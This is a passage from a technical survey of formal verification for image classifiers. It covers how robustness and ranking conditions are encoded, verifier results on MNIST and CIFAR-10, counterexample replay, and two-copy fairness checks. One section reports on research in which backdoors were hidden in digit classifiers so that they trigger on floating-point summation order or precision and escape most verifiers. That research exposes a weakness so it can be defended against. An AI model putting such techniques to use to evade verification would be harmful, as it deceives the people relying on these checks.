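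For strong robustness, the group lowered the MNIST thresholds to fit the scale. It applied the condition to seeds with at least 22% confidence and required that confidence to stay above 15%, 17% or 20%. No non-trivial proofs remained at the 17% and 20% thresholds. The three thresholds require logit leads of 0.46, 0.61 and 0.81, which is demanding if the seed's own lead is about 1.

The CIFAR-10 results were more ordinary. For strong robustness, violations increased as the required confidence rose from 30% to 40%, while timeouts barely changed. For smoothness, widening the tolerance led to more proofs and slightly more timeouts. The extra timeouts make sense because a seed with an easy counterexample at a tolerance of 10 points may need a difficult proof at 40.

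### The ranking results on CIFAR-10

Afzal and colleagues also compared standard robustness with the three ranking conditions, using k = 2. For affinity robustness on CIFAR-10, they put the four vehicles in one group, deer, dog and horse in another, and left bird, cat and frog on their own. The table gives the percentage of queries with each verdict.

| Images | Verdict | Standard | Top-2 | Relaxed top-2 | Affinity |
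|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | proved | 70.00 | 68.12 | 82.22 | 78.88 |
| MNIST | violated | 20.00 | 23.40 | 10.00 | 17.78 |
| MNIST | timeout | 10.00 | 8.48 | 7.78 | 3.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | proved | 72.13 | 45.20 | 51.48 | 53.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | violated | 14.43 | 13.48 | 9.18 | 9.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | timeout | 13.44 | 41.32 | 39.34 | 37.38 |

On MNIST, the verifier proves the relaxed condition for 74 seeds, compared with 63 for standard robustness. Only 9 seeds timed out under standard robustness, so at least two of the 74 are seeds for which the verifier had found a counterexample to standard robustness.

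On CIFAR-10, the number of proofs falls from 220 for standard robustness to 157 for relaxed top-2 robustness, a drop of more than 20 percentage points in the share of queries proved. Every network that is robust in the standard sense at a seed also satisfies relaxed top-2 robustness there, so all 220 queries are true under the relaxed condition, and αβ-CROWN failed to prove at least 63 of them. The same argument applies to affinity robustness, since each of the ten classes belongs to a group, and there αβ-CROWN left at least 58 true queries unproved.

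In his thesis, Afzal suggests that the extra layers are the cause, because these conditions consist of an "and" of "or"s while standard robustness is a single "or". This is plausible for the queries as encoded, but the formulas did not have to take that form. As shown earlier, relaxed top-2 robustness fails exactly when some class ranked third or lower at the seed reaches the winner's score. With ten classes, that is a single "or" of eight atoms, all of which occur in the nine-atom formula for standard robustness. A verifier that proves standard robustness has therefore also proved relaxed top-2 robustness.

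Affinity robustness with k = 2 is just as simple. It is the same as relaxed top-2 robustness if the seed's top two classes share a group, and the same as standard robustness otherwise. None of the ranking queries in the table needed added layers. The lost proofs all come from writing an easy condition in a difficult form. The experiments do not show how the layers perform on ranking conditions that mix "and" with "or", such as relaxed top-3 robustness.

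The fall in top-2 proofs must be interpreted differently, because standard robustness does not imply top-2 robustness. Some of these 305 queries may be false or harder to prove. The formula is also a plain "or" of 16 atoms, so the explanation about an "and" of "or"s cannot apply to it. The published top-2 figures are also inconsistent. Weighting the two datasets by number of queries gives 50.4% proofs overall, but the paper reports 54.49%.

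The group left the traffic signs out of the ranking tests because every seed has 100% confidence in one class and 0% in all others. That is not a good reason, since rankings depend on logits, which can differ even when the softmax confidences round to zero.

### How extra ReLUs make a proof harder

Relaxed top-2 robustness adds only 27 ReLUs to a CIFAR-10 network that has thousands, which is too few to explain the lost proofs. It matters more that the new layers tolerate so little imprecision.

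Take relaxed top-2 robustness for the 30 sign, whose violation formula has two brackets. Suppose "30" always leads "50" by at least 0.2, but the verifier's first bounds only place y₁ − y₂ between −0.5 and 3.5. Suppose also that "80" and "stop" never come close to "30", while the bounds say nothing useful about the second bracket. The verifier must then show that the first bracket is false, and its value is

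v₁ = ReLU(η − (y₁ − y₂)) + 0 + 0.

The true value of v₁ is zero throughout the ball, but the bounds allow the ReLU's input to range from −3.5 to 0.5, ignoring the tiny η. The usual straight line above the ReLU then allows v₁ to reach 0.41 at an input where "30" leads by 0.2. The final output must exceed η, and the first bracket can ensure this only if v₁ stays below η/2, or 0.00005. The bound of 0.41 is about 8,000 times this limit.

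In the plain query, the verifier would split on ReLUs inside the original network until its lower bound on y₁ − y₂ is above zero in every piece. The same splits help in the extended network only if the verifier recomputes the range of the added ReLU's input after splitting. If it reuses the initial ranges to save time, the loose line stays in place however much the splits have narrowed the values that input can take.

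The verifier can also split on the added ReLU. In one half, "30" leads by at least η, so the ReLU outputs zero and the proof for that half is complete. In the other half, "30" leads by less than η. No input in the ball falls in this half, but the verifier has to prove that, which is essentially the original question. In this example, the encoded query therefore takes at least as much work as the plain one.

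The sum encoding's layers therefore add no error if the first bounds already settle the important atoms, but otherwise even a slightly loose bound can make the proof fail. A score built from maximum and minimum degrades more gradually, because a bound that is 0.3 too low still proves a condition whose score never falls below 0.5. But it accumulates errors even when all the atoms are settled, as earlier examples showed. An experiment on the same benchmarks is needed to determine which effect dominates on real networks.

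### Where a gradient attack gets no signal

For each form of the violation formula, we can work out exactly where the sum encoding leaves PGD without a slope to follow.

For a plain "or" of atoms LE ≤ 0, the output is the sum of ReLU(η − LE) over the atoms. It is zero wherever every atom is false by at least η. For standard robustness, that is wherever the seed's class leads by at least 0.0001.

For DNF, each bracket with l atoms has a value v, the sum of ReLU(LE + η/l) over its atoms, and contributes ReLU(2η − v) to the output. This contribution is zero when v is at least 2η, which a single atom can cause if its LE ≥ (2 − 1/l)η. The contribution is at its maximum of 2η when every atom is true by at least η/l. If all atoms but one are true by that margin, the output changes only while the remaining atom's LE moves through an interval of width 2η, or 0.0002. Outside that interval the output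 is flat, so PGD has no direction to follow.

For a CNF formula with K brackets, the output rises in steps with the number of false brackets. A bracket whose atoms are all false by at least η adds η(1 + 1/K), and a clearly true bracket adds nothing. With two brackets, the steps are therefore at 0, 1.5η and 3η, and an output of η or less counts as a violation. The table compares this output with the maximum and minimum score for relaxed top-2 robustness of the 30 sign.

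| Logits (30, 50, 80, stop) | Sum of ReLUs | Maximum/minimum score | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1, 0), the seed | 0.00030 | 2 | holds |
| (3, 3.4, 1, 0) | 0.00015 | 2 | holds |
| (2.1, 3, 2, 0) | 0.00015 | 0.1 | holds |
| (1, 3, 2, 0) | 0 | −1 | violated |

In the third row, a violation would occur if "80" gained only 0.1 on "30". The score has fallen to 0.1, but the sum is the same as in the second row, which is still far from a violation.

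Afzal and colleagues attribute αβ-CROWN's lead over Marabou partly to PGD, but they don't say how many counterexamples PGD found. The flat steps in the encoded output weaken this explanation because they would leave PGD sampling mostly at random. A better-guided attack could therefore have found violations in some of the CIFAR-10 cases that timed out.

The maximum and minimum score guides the attack better, but imperfectly. At the seed, its value comes from the lead of "50" over "80", so PGD lowers "50" and raises "80". Lowering "50" increases the lead of "30", and once the two leads are equal, the attack may alternate between reducing them. The simplified score y₁ − max(y₃, y₄) avoids this by directing the attack straight to the change that matters. An engineer can attack the original network with this score and still use the sum encoding for the proof, because the attack and the proof don't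 need the same objective.

### The order in which to run the queries

The CIFAR-10 results suggest trying the simplest query that could settle the condition and encoding only what remains.

1. Simplify the formula by hand, in case it turns out to be a plain "or".
2. Attack the original network, using an objective that matches the condition.
3. Check standard robustness. A proof also establishes relaxed robustness, relaxed top-K robustness and, if every class has a group, affinity robustness.
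4. Try a plain "or" that is weaker than standard robustness but still implies the condition.
5. Add layers for the seeds that are still undecided.

For relaxed robustness at 80%, the query in the fourth step has the violation formula

y₂ ≥ y₁ + 1.386 or y₃ ≥ y₁ + 1.386 or y₄ ≥ y₁ + 1.386.

If no input satisfies it, no wrong class can lead by enough to count as a confident mistake. But an input can satisfy it without being a confident mistake. With logits (1, 3, 2.9, 0), "50" is 2 ahead of "30", but its confidence is only 47.8% because "80" is close behind. Only inputs of this kind require the nine atoms of the full formula. For relaxed top-K robustness, the fourth step consists of separate top-k queries for k from 2 to K.

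The queries should run in a different order when the condition is stronger than standard robustness. A counterexample to standard robustness also refutes strong robustness if the seed's confidence reaches the threshold for that condition to apply. A proof of strong robustness makes the standard query unnecessary, and strong robustness needs no added layers because it is encoded as a plain "or".

A property proved at one threshold also holds at any looser threshold. Relaxed robustness at 60% implies it at 80%, 90% and 95%, strong robustness at 40% implies it at 30%, and smoothness within 10 points implies it within 25. An engineer can therefore use binary search to find the strictest threshold that the verifier can prove.

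On CIFAR-10, checking standard robustness first would have settled relaxed top-2 robustness for 220 of the 305 queries. The encoded runs found violations in 28 of the other 85. This would have left at most 57 queries undecided, compared with the 120 timeouts that Afzal and colleagues report.

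## Checking what the verdict means

A verifier's answer on an extended network applies to the encoded query. What we can infer from it about the original condition depends on which answer the verifier returns.

A "proved" verdict applies to the original condition if the encoding is sound and the files contain the query that the engineer meant. If a slip puts one pixel's lower limit above its upper limit, no input satisfies the file, so the verifier correctly returns "unsat" for any network and the proof is worthless. Two checks that take little computation guard against this. The seed must satisfy the input lines, and the verifier must not return "unsat" on a wider ball in which an attack has already found a violation.

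A timeout is no evidence for or against the condition. On CIFAR-10, αβ-CROWN failed to prove at least 63 relaxed top-2 queries that were true. Timeouts should have their own column, because counting them as violations makes the network look worse, and dropping them from the total inflates the share of proofs.

A counterexample is a concrete input, so anyone can check it.

### Replaying a counterexample

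1. Check that every pixel lies within ε of the seed and within the valid brightness range. Solvers sometimes overstep a limit slightly, in which case the engineer should pull the pixel back and continue.
2. If the system only receives whole brightness steps, round the pixels to such steps. A violation that disappears here is real for the query as written, but this particular image cannot reach the classifier.
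3. Run the original network on the result, preferably with the software used in deployment.
4. Evaluate the original formula on the logits, using exact softmax. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them first prevents the exponentials from overflowing.

If the original condition fails on the input the verifier returns, the counterexample is real, no matter how loose the encoding was. Otherwise, evaluating the intermediate steps on the same input shows where the error is.

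| Added layers, recomputed | Linear formula | Original condition | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no violation | no violation | holds | rounding in the verifier, or a faulty export |
| violation | no violation | holds | the margin η |
| violation | violation | holds | the replacement of softmax |

Afzal and colleagues write that they observed no erroneous counterexamples in their experiments. They say this when discussing the added layers, whose false alarms come within 0.0002 of a real violation, and the remark can hardly cover the replacement of softmax. For the digit with 23.2% confidence, encoded smoothness within 25 points already fails at the seed. A verifier could therefore return the seed itself as a counterexample, and replaying it with exact softmax would show that it is erroneous.

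### When the replay fails

Lowering η helps only if the margin caused the error and the formula has at most two levels. If the condition then holds everywhere by more than 2η, the false alarm cannot recur. The solver's precision limits how small η can be.

Changing the encoding is more thorough. The score built from maximum and minimum has no margin, so it avoids errors from the margin at any depth. Softmax still needs extra atoms or a verifier that bounds softmax itself.

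Excluding the point in pixel space achieves little because its neighbours are nearly always false alarms too. The engineer would have to cut out a small box around it, and the proof would no longer cover that box. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the remaining region would take up to 6,144 boxes to describe.

It works better to exclude the point in the space of logits, with an atom that every real violation satisfies. Take the false alarm at (1.5, 3, 1.5, 1.4), where "50" passed the lead test for 80% with a confidence of only 60.7%. A confidence of at least 80% in "50" requires the sum S of exp(yᵢ − y₂) over the three rivals to be at most 0.25. Here S is 0.648. Because S is a convex function, it never lies below its tangent plane at any point, so the tangent plane at these logits must also be at most 0.25 wherever a real violation occurs. Rounded to the safe side, that gives

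0.224(y₂ − y₁) + 0.224(y₂ − y₃) + 0.202(y₂ − y₄) ≥ 1.39.

The left-hand side is 0.995 at the false alarm, which fails the test. The engineer adds this atom to the bracket for "50" and reruns the verifier. Each round requires a full run, and a new false alarm may turn up elsewhere. If every mistake in the ball is at least some fixed distance from 80%, a complete verifier needs finitely many rounds, since each atom removes a region of at least a certain size. With many classes, the number of rounds may still be impractically large.

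Afzal uses a similar loop inside a verifier to remove false counterexamples caused by loosened ReLUs. After each one, his program identifies neurons responsible for it and encodes them exactly. He proves that the same false counterexample cannot return and that the loop ends, at the latest when every neuron is encoded exactly. On 8,496 queries about handwritten digits, the program's two variants together solved 132 that αβ-CROWN, Marabou and two other verifiers all failed to solve, although αβ-CROWN solved more overall (6,261 against 5,446).

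After a false alarm, splitting the ε-ball may let the verifier prove the condition on the parts that don't contain the point, which leaves a smaller region to resolve. The false alarm itself remains, because the point still satisfies the encoded formula in whichever part contains it. Splitting the formula by wrong class likewise shows which of those classes have not been ruled out.

A false alarm is also a good starting point for an attack on the original condition, because it is often close to a real violation. If neither the attack nor another encoding settles the query, the result is "undecided", and recording it as a violation would be wrong.

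### Choosing η against the solver's precision

Suppose a solver accepts constraints that are off by up to 10⁻⁶. With η = 10⁻⁶ and a formula in DNF, the solver then accepts an output of 0 as meeting "output ≥ η". Clearly safe inputs produce an output of 0, so every input can count as a violation. At η = 10⁻⁴, the tolerance is only 1% of the threshold.

CNF requires more numerical precision from the solver. With K brackets, a true formula gives an output of at most η, while a single clearly false bracket raises it to η(1 + 1/K). The solver therefore has to distinguish outputs that differ by as little as η/K, which is 0.00002 for five brackets and η = 10⁻⁴.

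Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. A real violation in which several logits tie can produce an output of exactly η, and a downward rounding error would hide it. The engineer can partly guard against this by moving the threshold, testing for an output of at least 0.9η for DNF, or at most η(1 + 1/(2K)) for CNF, which is halfway to the first false bracket. The limits on near misses, 2η and η, still hold.

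The engineer can run the extended network on a few hundred inputs in both single and double precision, then choose η so that η/K is well above the largest difference. This only tests samples, so it doesn't guarantee that η is large enough. Setting η too high does little harm for conditions on confidence. With η = 0.01, a reported lead may be 0.02 too small, whereas replacing softmax for four classes already leaves an uncertainty of 1.1 in the lead.

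### Testing the layers before use

The added layers take only a few logits as input, so an engineer can test them without the classifier. For every test vector that makes the formula true, the layers' output must count as a violation. If a two-level formula is false by more than 2η, the output must not count as a violation. If it is false by 2η or less, either result is acceptable.

Take the violation formula for a 30 sign that the network may read as "50":

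(y₁ − y₃ ≤ 0 and y₂ − y₃ ≤ 0) or (y₁ − y₄ ≤ 0 and y₂ − y₄ ≤ 0).

With η = 0.2, the correct layers compute

```
v₁ = ReLU(y₁ − y₃ + 0.1) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃ + 0.1)
v₂ = ReLU(y₁ − y₄ + 0.1) + ReLU(y₂ − y₄ + 0.1)
output = ReLU(0.4 − v₁) + ReLU(0.4 − v₂)
```

and 0.2 or more means a violation. Now suppose a programmer has used the constant for "and", 0.3, in the last line as well.

| Logits (30, 50, 80, stop) | Formula | Correct output | Faulty output |
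|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1, 0) | false by 2 or more | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 3, 0) | true | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| (3, 1, 2, 0) | false by 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2.05, 1, 2, 0) | false by 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| (2, 2, 2, 0) | true, three-way tie | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The fault shows only in the tie, where the formula is true but the faulty output is below 0.2. A verifier could therefore "prove" a condition that fails. In the fourth row, the faulty version even looks better, because it avoids a false alarm.

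Random vectors would almost never expose this fault, because it appears only where both atoms of a bracket are within η/2 of zero. With η = 10⁻⁴ and logit differences spread over a range of ten, that happens about once in tens of billions of samples. Random tests do catch coarser errors, such as a reversed sign or a class number that is off by one. To expose this fault, the tester has to construct boundary vectors, first setting each atom to exactly zero while the rest of its bracket is true, then setting all atoms of a bracket to zero together, and then shifting each case slightly to either side.

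Conditions on confidence also need to be compared with exact softmax. A useful test vector for relaxed robustness at 80% is (0, 1.39, −20, −20), which gives "50" a confidence of 80.06% and a lead just above 1.386. An engineer who negated the formula before replacing softmax would require a lead of 2.485 and miss this vector.

For layers this small, a proof can replace testing. The example has six ReLUs, so a complete solver can check that no logit vector in an entire box satisfies the formula while the output stays below η.

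Published encodings need the same scrutiny. Evaluating the faulty input block in the *Reluplex* proof at ½ would have revealed the error. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) encountered the same flaw when they turned logical formulas into test networks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1 inclusive.

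### The network that actually runs

Even a sound proof about the right query usually describes an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The car runs the network in floating point, which rounds the result of every operation, so the order of additions matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ computed from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run.

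Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, since the deployed network doesn't use it. Interval bounds cover a deployed sum if they use the same order of operations, precision and rounding, but this isn't guaranteed if the order is unknown or varies.

To show that this can be exploited, they hid backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Each backdoor contains a neuron that computes a sum like the ones above, and the result depends on the precision or the order of additions. Depending on that result, the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or changes its predictions, which lowers accuracy to 0.11%. Of the five backdoored networks, two responded to precision and three to order. They ran the three order-sensitive networks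 in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. The first of these networks failed in five environments, the second in one, and the third in none. With PyTorch on a GPU, switching from one image at a time to ten raised the first network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

Szász and colleagues then tested the networks with eight verification methods in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a core component of αβ-CROWN. All ten configurations detected the first order-based backdoor, and four detected the second. None detected the third order-based backdoor or the backdoor triggered by a precision different from the verifier's. The researchers attribute the four detections of the second backdoor to luck, for example unusually wide intervals.

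These networks were built to deceive by someone who could alter the weights and knew the environment, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often proofs fail for honestly trained networks. Deviations in honestly trained networks are usually tiny, and requiring the seed's class to lead by slightly more than the largest deviation seen in tests is a reasonable precaution, though it doesn't protect against a backdoor. The added layers don't increase the deviations, because they never run in the car.

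An alternative is to verify the program code with tools that model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs, 450 of them safe and 462 containing a violation. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The right answers are known in advance, in some cases because the researchers tried every 32-bit input. One program checks that the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never falls as x rises. This is true for real numbers, but in single precision the function gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.0000029.

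On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for functions such as the exponential, in case its absence was causing the failures, made little difference. Tools improved markedly after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023. For now, though, an engineer with a classifier of useful size must rely on a proof about the ideal network and tests of the deployed one.

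### Does a real counterexample matter?

A counterexample can pass every check without being a mistake. Afzal shows a handwritten 0 that a person might also read as a 6 after the perturbation. The network classifies it as a 6, which violates standard robustness but is defensible.

His thesis measures how common this is. It defines an oracle as a function that assigns each image the set of labels an expert would accept. A counterexample is a false alarm if the network's answer is in that set. Since no expert can label thousands of images, the thesis approximates the oracle with the vote of other classifiers described earlier. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, a label needs four of thirteen votes to be accepted. If no label gets enough votes, the threshold drops step by step. If it reaches a single vote, the label predicted with the most confidence is accepted.

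Afzal drew 1,000 images from each dataset and ran αβ-CROWN on three networks for each. The thesis reports false-alarm rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but each rate matches the results for only one network at one ε. Across all the runs in its tables, the vote classed 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) as false alarms.

The check by eye, on one network per dataset, found more false alarms. After correcting the vote's errors in both directions, 79 of 695 digit counterexamples (11.4%) and 35 of 615 photograph counterexamples (5.7%) were false alarms. The thesis prints 12.86% for the digits, which doesn't match its own counts. The vote had recognised only 35 of the 79 false alarms for digits and 8 of the 35 for photographs. It also mistakes some real counterexamples for false alarms, perhaps because a perturbation that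 fools one network often fools similar ones, whose votes then make the wrong label look acceptable.

Afzal then ran the verifier again with his permitted-set condition, which allows any label that the vote accepts for the seed. For the digit network checked by eye, false alarms fell from 79 to 22, or 3.2% of counterexamples. But proofs rose only from 294 to 307, while real mistakes found rose from 616 to 660. So for many seeds, the verifier had first returned a defensible misreading even though the same ball also contained a real mistake.

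An engineer who judged a counterexample harmless and stopped there would have missed those mistakes. If a reading is acceptable, the engineer should add it to the output condition and run the verifier on the ball again.

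## Conditions that one output vector cannot settle

Every condition so far is a formula over the logits from one run of the network, with facts about the seed filled in as constants. Some requirements can't be written this way, no matter how deeply the engineer nests the "and"s and "or"s. Many of them can still be checked, but that takes a larger addition than a few layers after the logits.

| Missing from the formula | Example | What to add |
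|---|---|---|
| a second input that also varies | two applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision | a second copy of the network |
| what the input shows | the car slows down whenever a stop sign is in view | a network trained to detect stop signs |
| hidden neurons | every input that triggers the usual pattern for "1" gets the class "1" | connections that carry hidden values to the end |
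| the probability of a statement about several outputs | the car obeys a braking rule with probability above 50% | layers that multiply |
| other non-linear quantities | the exact confidence is above 60% | a function the verifier supports, or an approximation |

### Two copies in one network

Checking that a bank's classifier treats two applicants alike requires running it on two inputs, neither of which is fixed in advance. Self-composition combines two copies of the network, with identical weights, into a single network that takes both applicants' data as input and outputs both sets of logits. A condition on the pair of outputs is then an ordinary condition on the combined network's output.

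Athavale and colleagues use this to check global robustness, which drops the seed and compares all pairs of close inputs. The plain version, in which close inputs always get the same class, is useless. If one can get from any input to any other in steps shorter than ε, and no step may change the class, the network has to give the same answer everywhere. They therefore exempt pairs with low confidence:

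for every x and x′, if x and x′ are close and the confidence at x is above κ, then argmax N(x) = argmax N(x′).

Either input can take the role of x, so the class may change between close inputs only if the confidence is at most κ at both. Global fairness uses the same formula, but two inputs count as "close" when their sensitive attributes, such as gender, differ and all their other attributes agree within a tolerance.

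Marabou cannot compare two classes directly, so the group runs a separate query for each class i. Each query searches for a pair of inputs where the first copy of the network outputs i with confidence above κ, as computed with their softmax approximation, and the second copy does not output i. To check the second condition, they test whether the highest output minus the output for i is negative, and then whether it is positive. The first test is unnecessary because the highest output is never less than the output for i.

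They tried this on four small networks, each with up to 50 neurons, that predict credit risk, income, bar exam success and reoffending. The credit network had counterexamples to global robustness at thresholds below 70%, and Marabou proved it robust above 75%. A binary search found the 75% limit in 45 seconds. For the other three networks, the proofs for thresholds above 50% took at most 50 seconds each.

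Those last proofs need careful reading because the income and bar-exam networks both have two classes. With two classes, confidence never falls below 50%, so a threshold of exactly 50% exempts only ties, and the argument about small steps applies again. An engineer who gets such a proof should check whether the network ever changes its answer when only the continuous features vary.

The fairness results were more mixed.

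| Network | Sensitive attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | gender | 50% | proved | 10 s |
| Credit risk | age | 50% | proved | 11 s |
| Reoffending | gender | 50% | violated | 7 s |
| Reoffending | ethnicity | 50% | violated | 18 s |
| Reoffending | ethnicity | 99% | violated | 26 s |
| Reoffending | ethnicity | 99.9% | proved | 171 min |

The proof in the last row is doubtful. By the group's own rule, certifying this three-class network at 99.9% requires a proof at a threshold of 82.8%, and the counterexample at 99% rules out such a proof. Their sigmoid approximation can also be off by 0.005, which is more than the 0.001 between 99.9% and 100%.

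Doubling a network with n ReLUs raises the number of combinations of ReLU states from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. Dropping the seed probably adds more work than this. In a small ε-ball, many ReLUs stay in one state and the verifier can treat them as linear, while over the whole input space far more of them switch. The experiments don't separate the two effects, and the method has worked in them at a scale far below that of the image classifiers of Afzal and colleagues.

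### Generating the pairs and checking them

Using two copies of the network is not enough, because verifiers are generally designed for inputs that form a box, and the pairs of close inputs do not form one. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) adds two auxiliary networks, which the engineer constructs by hand instead of training. The first, the generator, turns each point of a box into a pair of close inputs. The second, the checker, takes both inputs and both outputs and computes a number that is at least zero exactly when the condition holds. The copies of the original network sit between the generator and the checker, so the verifier receives one network whose input is a box and whose output is a single number.

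For global robustness, the generator takes an input x and a shift τ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. It outputs x and x + τ, clipped to the permitted range. Clipping needs only a maximum and a minimum, which ReLUs can compute. As (x, τ) ranges over its box, the generator produces exactly the pairs of permitted inputs that differ by at most ε in each entry.

The checker also receives the inputs, so it can handle Lipschitz continuity by outputting K times the distance between the two inputs, minus the distance between the classifier's two outputs. For fairness, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the classifier for each value of the sensitive attribute and require every copy to output the same class. They call this criterion too simple for real use, since any network that doesn't receive the attribute as an input passes.

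The published example for monotonicity needs a correction. Suppose a credit score must not rise when an applicant's debts rise. The published condition compares all pairs in which the second applicant has at least as much debt as the first, but it lets every other feature differ too. Two applicants with equal debts and different incomes can then appear in either order, so they must get the same score. Only a network that ignores everything except debt can satisfy this condition. The generator should instead take one applicant and a second amount of debt, and output that applicant twice, once with the smaller amount and once with the larger. For applicants with n features, this also takes n + 1 input values instead of 2n.

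Boetius and Leue prove that the combined network meets its output condition exactly when the original network meets the global one. They report no experiments, but they name αβ-CROWN as a promising verifier because it accepts networks with branches and joins of any shape.

### A two-copy query, worked through

An invented classifier reads a single number x between 0 and 4 and chooses between two classes, "30" and "50". Its logits are y₁ = 2·ReLU(x − 1) for "30" and y₂ = ReLU(3 − x) for "50". The lead of "30" over "50" is g = y₁ − y₂, which equals 3x − 5 for x between 1 and 3, so the predicted class changes at x ≈ 1.667.

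The condition is global robustness with ε = 0.5 and a threshold of 80%. With two classes, 80% confidence is exactly a lead of 1.386. The combined network computes:

```
generator:  x in [0, 4],  t in [−0.5, 0.5]
            x′ = min(4, max(0, x + t))
copies:     g  = 2·ReLU(x − 1)  − ReLU(3 − x)
            g′ = 2·ReLU(x′ − 1) − ReLU(3 − x′)
checker:    score = min( max(1.386 − g, g′), max(1.386 + g, −g′) )
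```

The first maximum is positive if "30" leads by less than 1.386 at x or still leads at x′. The second is positive under the same condition for "50". With skip connections, the whole network needs nine ReLUs: two for the clipping, four for the copies and three for the checker. The verifier has to prove that the score is positive for every x and t in the box.

| x | x′ | Lead of "30" at x | Confidence at x | Lead of "30" at x′ | Score at 80% | Score at 90% |
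|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.28 | 1.78 | 1.84 | 86.3% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 2.15 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 81.0% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 59.9% | −0.5 | 0.99 | 1.80 |

The third row is a counterexample at 80% because the classifier outputs "30" with 81.0% confidence at 2.15 and "50" at 1.65. The class also changes in the fourth row, but the confidence there is too low to count. At 90%, which requires a lead of 2.197, the lowest score anywhere in the box is 0.35, so the condition holds. The lead changes by at most 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 within a pair, so the exact limit is 81.8% confidence.

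Even here, a verifier that bounds the two copies separately cannot prove the condition. Both g and g′ range from −3 to 6, so separate bounds don't rule out a pair with leads of 6 and −3. The proof depends on both copies receiving nearly the same x. When both inputs lie between 1 and 3, x cancels out and g′ − g is exactly 3t. But where a ReLU can be in either state, the verifier encloses it separately in each copy, so x cancels only partially. Boetius and Leue point to special encodings for twin networks as one way to improve on this.

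### A trained network as the definition of a concept

A car should slow down whenever a stop sign comes into view, but nobody can write "stop sign" as a formula over pixels. If anyone could, as Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out, there would be no need for machine learning to recognise one. They train a second network g for this task alone, which they call a specification network, and require that

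for every x, if g(x) = "yes" then N(x) = "decelerate".

Both networks read the same image, so the engineer can give them a shared input and join their logits into one output vector. The condition is then that "no" has a higher logit than "yes" in g, or that "decelerate" has a higher logit than every other command in N. This is an ordinary formula that can be compiled into added layers. Xie and colleagues instead extended Marabou to read several networks at once, and VNN-LIB 2.0 now has a notation for such queries.

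A specification network can also keep the verifier away from meaningless images. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. The engineer can therefore apply a condition only where the reproduction error is small. On handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues checked that the classifier's answers come with high confidence. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. With it, they were much easier to interpret. (Their "confidence" is a weighted sum of logits, so Marabou can handle it, but it isn't softmax. Adding 10 to all ten logits raises it by 1 and leaves softmax unchanged.)

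Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 queries on very small networks, with images shrunk to as little as 14 by 14 pixels. For digits, one query timed out and all the others ended in a counterexample. For each of the ten traffic sign classes tried, the verifier proved that the classifier outputs the class whenever the detector recognises it. The researchers think the low resolution made these proofs possible.

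Such a proof may also succeed only because the detector never answers "yes", which satisfies the condition trivially. These proofs cover every possible input, including noise, and it would be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed on all of them. Before trusting such a proof, an engineer should check that the detector recognises labelled images.

The same concern applies more widely, because the proof is only as reliable as g. If g classifies a patch of noise as a stop sign, the verifier may report a counterexample that doesn't matter for driving. If g misses a real stop sign, the condition places no requirement on that image, so the car can drive through the sign even though the proof holds. The second error is worse because the verdict doesn't reveal it. It is most likely to matter when both networks were trained on the same photographs and miss the same signs.

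Xie and colleagues propose training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest using public collections of specification networks and reference networks from regulators or testing bodies. A detector that many groups have examined deserves more trust than one the manufacturer recently trained, and without a learned detector there may be no formal condition to check.

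This is a good reply for finding faults, because a person can look at each counterexample, but it is weaker for giving a guarantee. If g misses 2% of stop signs in tests, the proof doesn't cover those signs, and g may miss more in snow or at dusk. Proving that g never misses a sign would require a definition of "stop sign", which is what g was meant to replace.

### Components in front of the network

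An ε-ball lets every pixel change independently, whereas a blurred lens changes all of them together. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriS, a method that puts a small network in front of the original one to produce such changes. The small network's only input is a number z between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the change.

For a filter that works the same way everywhere, such as blur or an echo, the new network outputs

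x* + z · (filtered x* − x*).

In one of the paper's examples, an echo turns the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) into (1, 2.5, 4, 3). At z = 0.5, the output is halfway between the two signals, (1, 2.25, 3.5, 3.5). Since the seed and the filter are fixed, a single linear layer can compute this output from z, and the verifier searches over one number instead of thousands of pixels. Duong and colleagues settled 94% of 3,564 such queries, either by proof or by finding a violation.

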